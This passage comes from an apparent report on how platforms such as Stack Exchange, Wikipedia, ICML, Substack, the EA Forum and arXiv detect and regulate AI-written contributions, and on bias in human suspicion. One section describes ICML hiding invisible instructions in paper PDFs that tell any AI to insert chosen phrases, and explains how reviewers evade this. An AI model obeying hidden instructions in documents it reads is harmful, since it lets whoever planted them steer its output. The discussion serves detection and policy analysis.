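| Expert 4 | 97% | 6% | 13% |
| Expert 5 | 93% | 1% | 7% |
| Majority of the five | 99% | 0% | 0% |

Each set contained only 30 human articles, so the last column is rough. It still shows that a forum shouldn't rely on one experienced regular as it would on a panel of five. Expertise can also go out of date. Expert 3 did well until the test included OpenAI's o1-pro, a model none of the experts had seen, and then caught only 5 of the 30 articles it wrote. All the models in the test are from 2024, so these experts might do worse on current ones. A panel is also expensive. The researchers paid each reader $2 per article, or $10 for a vote of five.

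Frequent AI use doesn't always make people better at detecting AI text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, 2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Frequent AI users were no more accurate than other participants. The passages were only about 100 words long, and the researchers asked about AI use in general rather than for writing. Either difference from Russell and colleagues' study could explain why the results don't match.

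Feedback helped. Participants who learned after each pair whether they were right averaged 65 percent correct, compared with 55 percent for the rest. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, and then did worse than chance. Moderators rarely get such feedback. If they remove a post and its author leaves, they may never learn whether they were right.

Someone who sees an accusation usually can't tell how well the accuser can recognise AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of accusations in Amazon reviews, notes that these could come from readers who can recognise it, readers who can't, or both.

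### What readers take as signs of AI

People often suspect AI use because the writing seems wrong for its setting. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, asked 74 students in Vermont what made writing look AI-generated. They also collected 11,882 tags that English Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they suspected of containing AI text. About half the tags gave a reason. The students often mentioned neutrality and a lack of emotion, while the editors often mentioned enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Each group was suspicious of writing that broke its own norms, since friends expect some feeling in a message and encyclopedia editors expect neutrality. Some students took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, while others took correct grammar as one.

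The researchers did not check whether these suspicions were correct, but the reasons given for them show that a judgement about authorship can really be a judgement about conduct. For example, a promotional tone is wrong in an encyclopedia whoever wrote it, so an editor can remove it without mentioning AI.

A few people can also strongly influence whom a community suspects. Three of the 797 editors placed 70 percent of the tags, so any blind spot they have affects far more pages than anyone else's. From July 2026, more than half of the stated reasons cited a noticeboard where editors coordinate work on suspected AI text, usually without further explanation. The noticeboard may contain good evidence, but a tag that only links to it adds no independent evidence.

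### Three experiments with freelancers' profiles

In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) tested whether readers' suspicions of AI use depend on who appears to have written a text. They invented freelance marketing writers and gave each one a name, an AI-generated photograph and a press release of 300 to 400 words. American participants each saw four profiles and rated how likely it was that AI had written the press release, how good the writing was, and how likely they would be to hire the writer.

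People had written all the press releases, so every suspicion was false. The researchers edited half of the releases by hand to provoke suspicion, making three sentences in each wordier and replacing common words with rarer ones. The first experiment compared White men with White women (334 participants), the second compared White men with Black men (334), and the third compared White American men with East Asian men (272).

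| Experiment | More suspected group | Less suspected group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men: 42.2% | Women: 35.3% |
| Race | White: 40.2% | Black: 37.2% |
| Nationality | East Asian: 42.0% | White American: 35.1% |

Participants suspected men significantly more often than women. This gap appeared in the releases that the researchers had edited to sound like AI, while participants suspected men and women about equally in the unedited ones. The difference between White and Black writers could easily be due to chance. The nationality gap was significant in a simple comparison, but not after the researchers accounted for writing style.

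These results don't support the common claim that readers always suspect minorities more. The researchers had predicted that readers would suspect White men more, because of their association with technology, and East Asian writers more, because readers might assume they needed help with English. Only the gender result clearly fits those predictions.

The gender result also calls for caution. All three experiments included White men with the same two names, Brett Larsen and Graham Meyer, and participants suspected them 42, 40 and 35 percent of the time. These rates differ by up to seven percentage points, as much as the gap between men and women. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable, because the same people judged both groups, but a gap of this size might not appear with other readers or texts.

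Writers in every group received much lower ratings when readers suspected them of using AI. As suspicion rose from its lowest to its highest level, participants' willingness to hire the writer fell from about 75 to 40 on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of the writing fell too. The researchers found no conclusive evidence that gender, race or nationality affected either rating once they controlled for suspicion. Men could still receive slightly lower hiring scores on average because readers suspect them more often. If each extra suspicion lowers a writer's score by up to 35 points, a gap of seven percentage points in how often readers suspect men would lower men's average by at most about 2.5 points.

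Suspicion may not have caused the whole drop in ratings, because the researchers did not assign it at random. A reader who finds a press release dull might rate it poorly and also conclude that an AI wrote it. The hiring decisions were also hypothetical, so they don't show how much work a real freelancer would lose.

### Teenagers who say teachers wrongly accused them

*The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024), a report for the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found a much larger racial gap in accusations. In its survey of American teenagers, which Ipsos conducted from March to May 2024, 20 percent of Black teenagers said that a teacher had flagged their work as AI-generated when it was not, compared with 10 percent of Latino teenagers and 7 percent of White teenagers. The report describes the overall figure, 10 percent, as a share of all teenagers, but its chart covers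 only the 771 of 1,045 respondents whose teachers had taken a position on AI use.

The survey is good evidence that many teenagers, and especially Black teenagers, believe a teacher has wrongly accused them, but it can't establish that they were right. Some may have used AI and denied it, even in a confidential survey. Others may not think that using a writing assistant counts as using AI. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 41 percent of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork said they used a reading or writing assistant, such as Grammarly, and 35 percent of all teenagers did not know or understand their school's rules on AI. The 2024 survey counted students rather than assignments, so it doesn't give a false positive rate. It also doesn't separate teachers' suspicions from detectors' mistakes. About 70 percent of the students whose work a teacher had flagged said it had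 also gone through a detector, while 27 percent said it had not.

The racial gap could come from teachers' prejudice or from other differences between students' experiences. Among teenagers who used generative AI, 59 percent of those who were Black and 47 percent of those who were White had used it for help with homework. Word In Black (2026) reports that a Pew survey from autumn 2025 also found that Black and Hispanic teenagers used chatbots for schoolwork more than White teenagers did. Teachers who see a lot of AI use may become more suspicious of honest students too. Black teenagers were also more likely than White teenagers to say that a teacher had asked them to use AI for help with writing or organising their thoughts (27 percent compared with 11 percent). If AI comes up more often in their classes, their teachers may also check for it more often.

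The survey and the freelancer experiments could both be right. Participants in the experiments judged strangers, whereas teachers have expectations about what each student can write. A teacher who underestimates a Black student may find that student's best work suspicious. Neither study tested this explanation. Hashemzadeh's *Why are Black students more likely to be falsely accused* describes a two-year study by Taylor McGee of Christopher Newport University that will examine teachers' judgements and possible biases. McGee's study has no results yet.

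There is even less evidence on whether people are more likely to suspect autistic writers. Chambers and Kelley cite a professor who was accused over emails and a student who thought her "formulaic" style was to blame. These accounts show that autistic writers are accused, but not how often, or whether they are accused more than others.

### What suspicion does to writers

*Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) summarises a December 2025 RAND survey of over 1,200 students. In the survey, 86 percent of college students believed their teachers were checking for AI, and older students worried more than younger ones about being accused of cheating.

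Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tested whether the threat of detection changes how people write. All 21 writers had a chatbot to help them with an opinion piece, and half were warned that a detector would scan their work. 251 judges then compared pairs of pieces and chose the one they thought a person had written. They chose the warned writer's piece 54 percent of the time, although the two groups' vocabulary and sentence structure did not measurably differ. The statistical test used 1,999 comparisons, but the pieces came from only 21 writers, so two or three with an unusually personal style could have produced the difference.

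Morgenstern and colleagues worry that writers will limit what they say to avoid suspicion. They describe becoming anxious about every em dash in their own paper. But changing one's style to satisfy one audience can make another suspicious. A writer who adds warmth for the students may look more like an AI to a Wikipedia editor.

An accusation can also be a way to win an argument. The same researchers showed students an invented exchange in which one person responds to a disagreement with "this feels very chatgpt". Some students thought the remark was meant to silence the other person. One wrote that it "shuts down the ability to bring genuine concerns up". A forum could treat such remarks as a conduct problem and require members to report their suspicions privately.

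None of these studies followed people after an accusation, so they don't show how many change their style or leave a community because of one.

### Bias in judging conduct

A forum can't avoid bias simply by switching to a conduct rule. Madden and colleagues cite evidence that Black students in the United States face the highest rates of school discipline, though they are no more likely to misbehave. KVIA, a local news outlet, reports that they are also more likely to receive harsher punishments for subjective reasons such as "disruptive behavior". Kadoma and colleagues cite research in which Black workers received lower performance ratings than White workers, probably because of bias. This evidence comes from schools and workplaces, whereas forum moderators often see only a username. They therefore have less to be prejudiced about, but a person's dialect or choice of subject can still reveal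 a lot about who they are.

Vague conduct rules leave the most room for bias. Anyone can check whether a cited manual exists, but a moderator can enforce a rule against "low effort" answers more strictly on people they distrust.

Suspicion of AI can also affect decisions that are supposed to be about conduct. If suspicion caused even part of the drop in the freelancers' ratings, a moderator who thinks an AI wrote the wireless answer will probably judge it more harshly than the same answer from a trusted regular. The moderator might cite poor quality as the reason for removing it, but the real reason would be that the author sounded like an AI.

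A forum comparing the two biases should look at the number of extra mistakes as well as the ratio between groups. Suppose a conduct reviewer wrongly condemns 1 percent of one group's harmless posts and 2 percent of another's. The second group faces twice the risk, or 10 extra mistakes per 1,000 harmless posts. In the gender experiment, participants suspected men only 1.2 times as often as women, but that meant 69 extra false suspicions per 1,000 press releases. A forum wouldn't remove every post that a reader suspects, and a careless conduct reviewer could be wrong much more than 2 percent of the time. But when readers wrongly suspect a third or more of human texts, even a mild bias affects many innocent people.

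Hiding account names from reviewers would remove some of the bias under either kind of rule. It wouldn't help people whose ordinary style sounds like AI, because the reviewer still has to read the text. A conduct rule can at least require the reviewer to name a specific fault, which a second reviewer can check for without knowing that anyone suspected AI.

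## Platforms that ban or label AI-written contributions

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022 and left its volunteer moderators to work out which answers came from ChatGPT. They could suspend an account for 30 days on a first offence. Less than six months later, the company that runs the site concluded that many of the suspended users were probably innocent. It told the moderators to stop issuing these suspensions, and they went on strike.

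English Wikipedia and a large machine-learning conference have since adopted bans that require better proof. Substack and the EA Forum have chosen labels instead.

### Stack Exchange's ban and the moderators' strike

On 29 May 2023, Stack Exchange, which runs Stack Overflow and other question-and-answer sites, sent its moderators private guidance that it published in full two months later (Stack Exchange, 2023). Company staff had run AI detectors on posts from before ChatGPT, and 32 percent were flagged, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points.

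Under the guidance, the only acceptable proof of AI use was a freely given admission, and moderators were not to ask for one. An answer counted as an admission if it included text about ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff that was obviously pasted from the chatbot. Neither writing style nor suspicious timing counted, though timing could prompt a moderator to check the quality of someone's answers. Moderators could still suspend people for posting many poor answers, but the company added, "Just don't make it about GPT". It also ended the 30-day suspensions for a first offence and promised to review existing suspensions of 90 days or more. Shorter suspensions would stand unless the user complained.

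The ban remained in place, but moderators could enforce little beyond their existing conduct rules, and one commenter under the published guidance called it "a ban in name only".

The company had strong evidence against detectors. Philippe, who led its community team, reported in *GPT on the platform* a test of a free detector from Hugging Face on 500 answers from before ChatGPT, each at least 400 characters long.

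| Detector threshold | Human answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 in 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.97 | 1 in 20 |
| 0.9975 | under 1 in 50 |

The company wanted an error rate below 1 in 50 before it would discuss using a detector. That means fewer than ten mistakes in a sample of 500, so the last row is approximate. Philippe also warned that a detector with such a high threshold might catch very little AI text.

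A cap of 1 in 50 would still have been too loose for scanning every answer. In early 2023 the company estimated that GPT produced about 700 answers a week, or about 2.5 percent of the total, which implies about 28,000 answers a week. A detector that just met the cap would have wrongly flagged about 550 answers a week, but Philippe expected about 150 wrong suspensions in six months at the same rate. The company therefore seems to have meant that one suspension in 50 could be wrong, not that the detector could wrongly flag one in 50 human-written answers.

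These results show that moderators should not have trusted the free detectors of 2023, but the tests didn't measure how often moderators were wrong. Critics of the guidance objected that moderators had never relied on detectors alone. The company agreed that moderators used other signs too, but argued that people had learned what ChatGPT "sounds like" partly from detectors that didn't work.

Philippe based his case against the suspensions on a mismatch between the number of GPT answers they implied and the number the company estimated. Among people who posted at least three answers in a given week, the share suspended within three weeks rose from about 0.4 percent to 6.6 percent after moderators gained the power to suspend for a first offence. If each suspended person had posted three GPT answers, Stack Overflow would have received at least 330 such answers a week. The company estimated 70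 to 100.

If each person posted three answers, 330 answers would come from 110 people and 100 answers from about 33. Taken literally, these figures mean that at least two-thirds of the suspensions were mistakes. That share is high enough to cast doubt on both the company's estimate and the moderators.

The estimate relied on the drafts the site automatically saves as people type. Someone who pastes in a finished answer leaves few drafts, so the company could estimate the number of pasted answers from the overall pattern. But someone who pasted in an answer and then edited it for several minutes would look like an ordinary writer. The company had also checked that the method's results matched the number of actions moderators took in early 2023, so it had partly relied on the moderators' judgement to validate figures it later used against them. The suspension count could also include suspensions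 for answers written weeks earlier, when there were far more GPT answers.

Philippe conceded that the share of mistakes might still be small. The company could not list the wrong suspensions because it believed nobody could reliably tell GPT answers from human ones.

The most convincing part of the company's case, which doesn't depend on the estimate, is that staff reviewing an appeal often couldn't check whether a moderator had been right to suspend someone for GPT use, though they almost always could for other offences. A host that can't check its penalties has no good way to correct the wrong ones, even if most are right.

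The company's claim about national bias is harder to assess. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for GPT use as their share of activity would predict, and users in India 1.75 times as many, compared with 0.6 times in the United States. As another commenter pointed out, these figures show bias only if people in every country use AI equally. In Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of developers, 84 percent of respondents in India used or planned to use AI tools, the highest share of any country. But people who use AI tools don't necessarily paste in their answers, so the survey doesn't settle the question. Detectors of that period also did flag most of the exam essays by non-native speakers that Liang and colleagues tested.

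Philippe also suggested that suspensions were driving away the site's most active members. The number of people who posted at least three answers a week had fallen by 42 percent since ChatGPT's release, or about 2.4 percent a week. By the company's calculation, suspensions alone could account for a fall of 2.2 percent a week. Other causes would then explain only about 0.2 percentage points of the weekly fall, although the number had been falling since 2016.

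The strike began in June 2023. Moderators objected to the standard of proof and to the secrecy of the guidance, because the public had seen only a shortened version. Stack Exchange released the full text in late July, after an interim policy had replaced it. A commenter wrote that the two sides were moving towards agreement on ways for people to identify AI text without an admission. The strike ended in August after negotiations.

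### How English Wikipedia arrived at its ban

English Wikipedia started with a rule closer to judging conduct. Deleting an article there normally takes a week of discussion, but in August 2025 editors let administrators delete some AI-written articles immediately, 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported. They did so because people could create bogus articles faster than the usual process could remove them.

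An article qualifies for speedy deletion if it still contains a chatbot's reply to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains that the rule's drafters took this to mean the submitter had not proofread the text. An article also qualifies if its references are invented or irrelevant. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of beetle research cited in a computer science article. Editors also keep a list of stylistic signs, including curly quotation marks and overuse of "moreover". According to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, the speedy deletion page warns that these signs alone are not enough to conclude that an AI wrote something.

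The first ban on AI writing itself covered new Wikipedia articles but not AI text added to existing ones. The guideline, adopted on 24 November 2025, stated that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with the near-total ban on generating or rewriting article text. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) also reports overwhelming support, in a discussion among more than 40 editors, which is a small group to decide a rule for the whole encyclopedia.

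Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the ban, told Adair that AI agents could do damage on a much larger scale than people, even people who use AI. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles, although Wikipedia requires bots to have prior approval. Another editor, Barkeep49, defended the ban as a way to keep the encyclopedia human-written. Only Barkeep49's reason would still apply if AI text became as reliable as human text.

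### How Wikipedia separates removing text from punishing people

Wikipedia bans text because AI wrote it, but an editor can often enforce the ban without proving that AI did. Suppose a new editor adds three paragraphs about a river, and the prose sounds like ChatGPT. A reviewer checks the cited sources and finds that one doesn't mention the flood it is cited for. The reviewer can remove that claim under Wikipedia's older rule on verifiability, which applies whoever wrote it. If the person's other recent edits have the same fault, the reviewer also has evidence for a block. If every source supports the text, the only evidence left is the style of the prose, which is not enough to justify a sanction.

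Once editors have established that someone has a history of AI use, Wikipedia's guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* lets them revert a series of that person's edits without reviewing each one. The edits must match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely AI-generated. The person must also be blocked for AI use, be inactive, or have admitted the AI use and agreed to a clean-up. Otherwise, editors must first agree on a noticeboard that removal is appropriate. If the person is blocked, editors must allow time for an appeal, usually about a week.

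Anyone who wants to restore the removed text must first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it. If a blocked editor made 300 edits and each takes ten minutes to check, reviewing them all would take 50 hours. If 240 of them came from an AI, removing everything also deletes 60 edits the editor wrote without AI, which perhaps nobody will restore. Wikipedia accepts that loss only after editors have identified a person with a history of AI use.

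This does not rule out mistakes about people. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor of 16 years describes a wrong accusation and failed complaints to two oversight bodies.

Wikipedia has also begun to check pasted text for direct evidence of chatbot use. Text copied from a chatbot often contains hidden metadata. A warning that went live on English Wikipedia in September 2026 detects this metadata and asks the editor whether to keep the text. In Wikimedia Foundation's *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check*, the developers accept that the warning will miss some AI text because the metadata keeps changing. Volunteers who tested an early version found that it missed text copied with Claude's copy button and text pasted normally from a phone's clipboard. Even when the warning works, the metadata shows only that the text came through a chatbot, not whether the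 chatbot wrote it or just corrected its punctuation.

### Using a detector to decide which sources to check

Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings university classes to Wikipedia, runs its participants' edits through Pangram but does not treat a flag as proof. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that flagged text is likely to contain claims that its cited sources don't support. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the participant to quote the source passage behind each claim. The text is allowed back only if the participant can do so.

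As in the worked example, a detector selects posts for review and a person judges the fault. A participant whom Pangram wrongly flags has to do some extra work but has a clear way to put things right. However, a careful AI user can pass the same test, even though Wikipedia forbids their text.

The share of participants' text that Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025. Wiki Education then began giving guidance and sending alerts, and the share has since fallen to just above 10 percent. In a survey of instructors, 87 percent of those who had received alerts called them somewhat or very useful. But the fall may not be entirely due to less AI use, because participants learned that flagged text meant extra work, and some may have learned to avoid flags by rewording AI text or using a humanizer. Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

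### Planted phrases in peer review

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) enforced its 2026 ban using direct evidence that the conference had created. Reviewers stated whether they preferred to work without AI or with limited help, such as having it explain background concepts or polish a finished review. Authors could insist on reviewers who used no AI. The ban exempted spelling and grammar checkers and ordinary web search.

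*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) explains how the organisers caught people who broke the rule. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each submitted paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any AI to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the result would usually include the phrases without noticing. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had found the hidden instruction and was reporting it.

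This method protects honest reviewers well because the organisers chose the phrases at random. Suppose an honest review happens to contain 20 phrases from the dictionary. The chance that the organisers picked two of those 20 for that paper is

(20 × 19) / (170,000 × 169,999),

or about 1 in 76 million. The conference received about 80,000 reviews. If people had written all of them without AI, the chance of even one wrong match would be about 1 in 1,000. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.01 percent would wrongly flag about eight. A reviewer with an unusually formal style also runs hardly any extra risk, since the organisers pick the phrases without regard to how anyone writes.

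The organisers found and deleted 795 reviews by 506 people who had been assigned to work without AI. All of them had either asked for that rule or said they would accept it. The organisers also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool, along with all their reviews, because more than half of each person's reviews contained the phrases.

The heaviest penalty was the rejection of papers. Many submissions had an author who had to review other papers in return. If that author broke the rule, the organisers rejected the submission. They rejected 497 papers this way, about 2 percent of the total. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that a breach can lead to the rejection of all of a reviewer's submissions, "regardless of the merit of the submission". Co-authors who had followed every rule lost their papers too, which is unfair to them even when the proof against the reviewer is strong.

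Agarwal and colleagues expressly did not judge the quality of the 795 reviews, so this was purely a rule about who wrote them. The planted phrases were good proof of a violation because the rule forbade almost all use of AI. They would have been much less useful against reviewers who were allowed some AI help. Such a reviewer might write an honest critique, then give it to a chatbot with the PDF and ask for smoother prose. The phrases could appear in that review even though the reviewer had followed the rules.

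The method also missed an unknown number of people. In tests shortly before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time. But a reviewer could defeat the method by rewording the AI's text, or by typing out questions instead of uploading the PDF. The trick was also publicly known for almost the entire review period. The 795 cases are therefore a minimum, and those reviewers were probably among the least careful.

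For 2026, ICLR, another machine-learning conference, instead let authors and reviewers use AI if they disclosed it. The organisers planned penalties for false claims and invented references, whether or not an AI had produced them. They still had to judge authorship when they suspected that someone had used AI extensively without disclosing it.

### Labels on Substack and the EA Forum

Since 21 July 2026, readers of the newsletter platform Substack have been able to select "scan for AI text" on a new post and see what percentage Pangram attributes to AI (McPhee, 2026, *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*). Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, argued that the harm comes from a mismatch between what readers expect and what they get. On that view, a writer who openly uses AI would not mislead anyone.

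According to Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content* (2026), Substack's Pangram scan works on posts and comments of more than 100 words. Writers can scan their drafts before publishing, add a statement about how they work, and flag or remove results they consider inaccurate. This appeal is generous because the writer doesn't have to convince a moderator. But someone who pasted in a chatbot's essay can also remove the result, so readers can infer very little from a missing result.

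Some writers still saw the feature as a threat. 404 Media's *Substackers say new AI detection tool is a witch hunt* reports that Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, told followers that one false accusation could tarnish a writer's reputation almost irreversibly. Tech Trenches' *Substack AI detector who pays* points out that readers start the scans, but the results attach to the writer. Readers who distrust a writer can therefore expose that person to more wrong results by scanning more of their posts. The 100-word minimum adds to the risk because Pangram gets its best results on much longer texts.

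The EA Forum first required authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. The EA Forum (2026) reports that some authors disclosed too much, adding warnings when they had used AI only for research, while others disclosed too little, claiming to have substantially edited low-effort AI posts. On 3 July 2026 the moderators replaced the requirement with automatic labels based on Pangram's score: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written", "~Entirely AI Written", or no label.

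The moderators use broad bands so they don't have to trust an exact score, and they set the boundaries so some posts with a little AI writing get no label. Authors can see the label on a draft before they publish. Anyone who disagrees with the label can email the moderators or report their own post.

The moderators rejected a ban because some writers find AI helpful and some readers don't mind it. They also rejected leaving everything to votes, because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained few or no ideas, which readers discovered only after spending time on them. A label at the top lets readers decide whether to read a post before they start. The forum also keeps some conduct rules. Moderators can make a bad AI-written post less visible, and they use the existing rule against spam to ban people who mass-produce AI replies to build a reputation.

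The EA Forum's moderators call Pangram "remarkably accurate" in their earlier scans, but they used those scans to decide which posts needed disclosure and describe no independent check on who wrote the posts. Their impression is therefore weaker evidence than the controlled tests. The forum also recommends that non-native speakers ask an AI to correct their grammar. Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram often flags human essays after such minor corrections, so someone who follows this advice may receive a label. The label could be accurate about the wording and still lead readers to think less of the author's ideas.

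Forum members disagree about whether it should matter who wrote the words. One commenter wanted to know whose words they were reading because they valued direct contact with another person, which votes can't provide. Another objected that an author could restate an AI's faulty reasoning in their own words and get no label, while an author who had checked every claim in AI-drafted prose could get one. The label helps the first commenter much more than the second, who would need something like Wikipedia's source checks.

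### What direct evidence misses

A ban can miss most violators even if it rarely implicates anyone wrongly. Suppose a planted marker exposes only 5 percent of AI posts but wrongly implicates one human post in a million. On the forum with 100,000 posts a year, 5,000 of them AI-written, it would expose 250 AI posts, miss 4,750, and almost certainly implicate no human ones. A match would still be stronger evidence of AI writing than a flag from a detector that catches 90 percent of AI posts and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of human ones.

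The people who escape depend on the kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Where hosts have used it | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given admission | Stack Exchange in 2023 | Anyone who says nothing |
| Leftover chatbot reply | Stack Exchange, Wikipedia | Anyone who reads the text before posting it |
| Invented or irrelevant references | Wikipedia | Anyone who checks the references |
| Metadata in pasted text | Wikipedia | Anyone whose way of copying removes it |
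| Planted phrases | ICML | Anyone who rewords the review or finds the instruction |

Some of these evasions do the platform little harm. Someone who avoids deletion on Wikipedia by checking every reference has done much of what Wikipedia's editors want. Deleting a chatbot's opening line improves nothing and makes more work for the next reviewer. Bans that rely on faults such as invented references therefore still do some good when people learn to evade them, but planted phrases stop being useful once everyone knows how to remove them.

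This also helps explain why Wikipedia's editors could apply a high standard of proof when Stack Exchange's moderators could not. Wikipedia expects sources for its claims, so an editor who can't prove that an AI wrote a paragraph can still remove it if the sources don't support it. An answer on Stack Overflow often has no sources, and judging it may require an expert. When the company ruled out writing style and detector results as evidence, moderators lost their quickest way to deal with AI answers, and finding the bad ones was still just as hard.

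The home computing forum is in a similar position to Stack Overflow. The answer about the wireless connection cites nothing, and the forum can't easily hide an instruction in a question that its members write. Under a ban on AI answers that accepted only direct evidence, the forum could remove this answer only if the poster admitted using a chatbot or had left part of the chatbot's reply in the text.

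## Platforms that act on conduct, volume or quality

Authors who submit AI output that nobody checked, such as a paper with an invented reference, can now lose access to arXiv for a year. arXiv is the main site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. It lets authors write with AI, but they must report any significant use, and everyone who signs a paper is responsible for its contents, however the text was produced.

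Under a rule like this, moderators don't have to determine whether AI wrote a contribution, which Stack Exchange couldn't do. They still have to identify a fault in it, and some faults are much easier to prove than others.

### arXiv's one-year ban

Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced the one-year ban in May 2026. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that he did so in a thread on X, not on a formal page of the arXiv site. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what an AI had written, and a section chair has to confirm it. 404 Media quotes Dietterich's examples, which include invented references, a chatbot's leftover offer to revise a summary, and an instruction to fill in a table with real numbers. After the year ends, arXiv will accept a banned author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed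 journal or conference has already accepted them.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version of that last condition to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and only some of them then have to get their work through peer review first, typically for three papers. He also said that arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers and that readers can report any it misses. Like Wiki Education, arXiv uses the software only to decide where to look.

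arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, so one person's carelessness can get the others suspended for a year. It makes an exception for people listed without their consent. It also would not suspend a physics collaboration of thousands because one member posted a bad paper. It would leave the collaboration to find and punish that member, and might then suspend the member too. A team of four gets no such exception, although three of its members may know as little about the reference list as most members of a large collaboration do.

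The rule is mostly about conduct, but Sigurðsson's wording, "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", suggests that moderators must also show that an AI was involved. An invented reference doesn't always prove this. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Some could have come from deliberate manipulation or from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. arXiv can decline a paper with falsified content whoever falsified it, so moderators rarely need to establish whether an AI was involved before rejecting one. That question matters more for the fixed one-year penalty, which Dietterich announced only for unchecked AI output.

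### How good the proof is

A chatbot's offer of help left in a text is close to conclusive evidence. References need more care, because software that looks for fabricated ones makes mistakes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its first version, which had put the rate of fabricated references in surveys of AI research at 17 percent. When the researchers reread the reference lists of 50 surveys from their source files, the rate fell to about 0.14 percent. Most of the original figure came from errors in extracting and classifying the references. If a tool flagged 17 percent of references and only 0.14 percent were fabricated, more than 99 percent of its flags would be wrong.

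A moderator can correct such errors by searching for the work, which usually takes a few minutes. An author might still be punished unjustly for copying a bad reference from someone else's paper without using AI. That is careless too, but few people would think it deserves a year's ban.

### What arXiv's moderators missed before the ban

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv and three other collections. They searched for each title in large databases of academic work and then in Google Scholar. Some references failed to match even before chatbots became common, because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only the increase over that earlier level. By August 2025 this increase had reached 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, or about 3,350 a month. The method estimates how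 many references are invented but can't identify which ones, so a moderator couldn't use it to ban anyone.

The team also analysed 30,981 papers that arXiv had rejected. Invented references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted papers. Moderators do not check reference lists systematically, so they were evidently rejecting such papers for other faults. Even so, an estimated 79 percent of all invented references were in papers that arXiv accepted. The data end before the ban, so these figures reflect arXiv's ordinary moderation, which judged papers on their content, rather than the new penalty.

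Few of the papers were full of invented references. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that many apparently legitimate papers contain a few invented references each. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* found the inventions concentrated in a few papers, but it re-examined only 50 papers, all of them surveys.

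arXiv now receives roughly 40,000 papers a month. If 3.6 percent of them contained an invented reference, strict enforcement would produce over 1,400 cases a month, most with several authors. The ban may have made authors more careful, so the number could be lower. Sigurðsson gave CERN Courier no figure for suspensions. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could enforce the rule on such a scale.

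arXiv may not need to catch everyone, however. Economist Writing Every Day, a blog, quotes Sigurðsson as explaining that the added penalty is largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from "trying repeatedly". Before the ban, someone whose paper moderators rejected could send another the next day. A one-year suspension saves the time that moderators would have spent on the later attempts, even if many other offenders go unnoticed.

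The penalty will fall mostly on newcomers. On arXiv, last-named authors on papers with invented references had published 62 percent fewer earlier papers than last-named authors on comparable papers, and invented references were much less common in work by large teams. The faults are real, so this doesn't show bias. But a one-year ban followed by compulsory peer review sets back a new researcher more than a professor with a long list of publications.

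Peer review is also poor at catching invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 preprints from bioRxiv, a biology server, that had unmatched references, and found that 85 percent of the invented references were still there. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025.

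### Errors that leave no trace

An author can avoid the ban by checking the references and deleting the chatbot's comments, but neither step makes the paper's findings true. 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool to write up an experiment that had never taken place, which took 54 seconds. If the references in such a paper are real and the numbers plausible, a moderator who does not repeat the experiment has little evidence for judging whether it happened.

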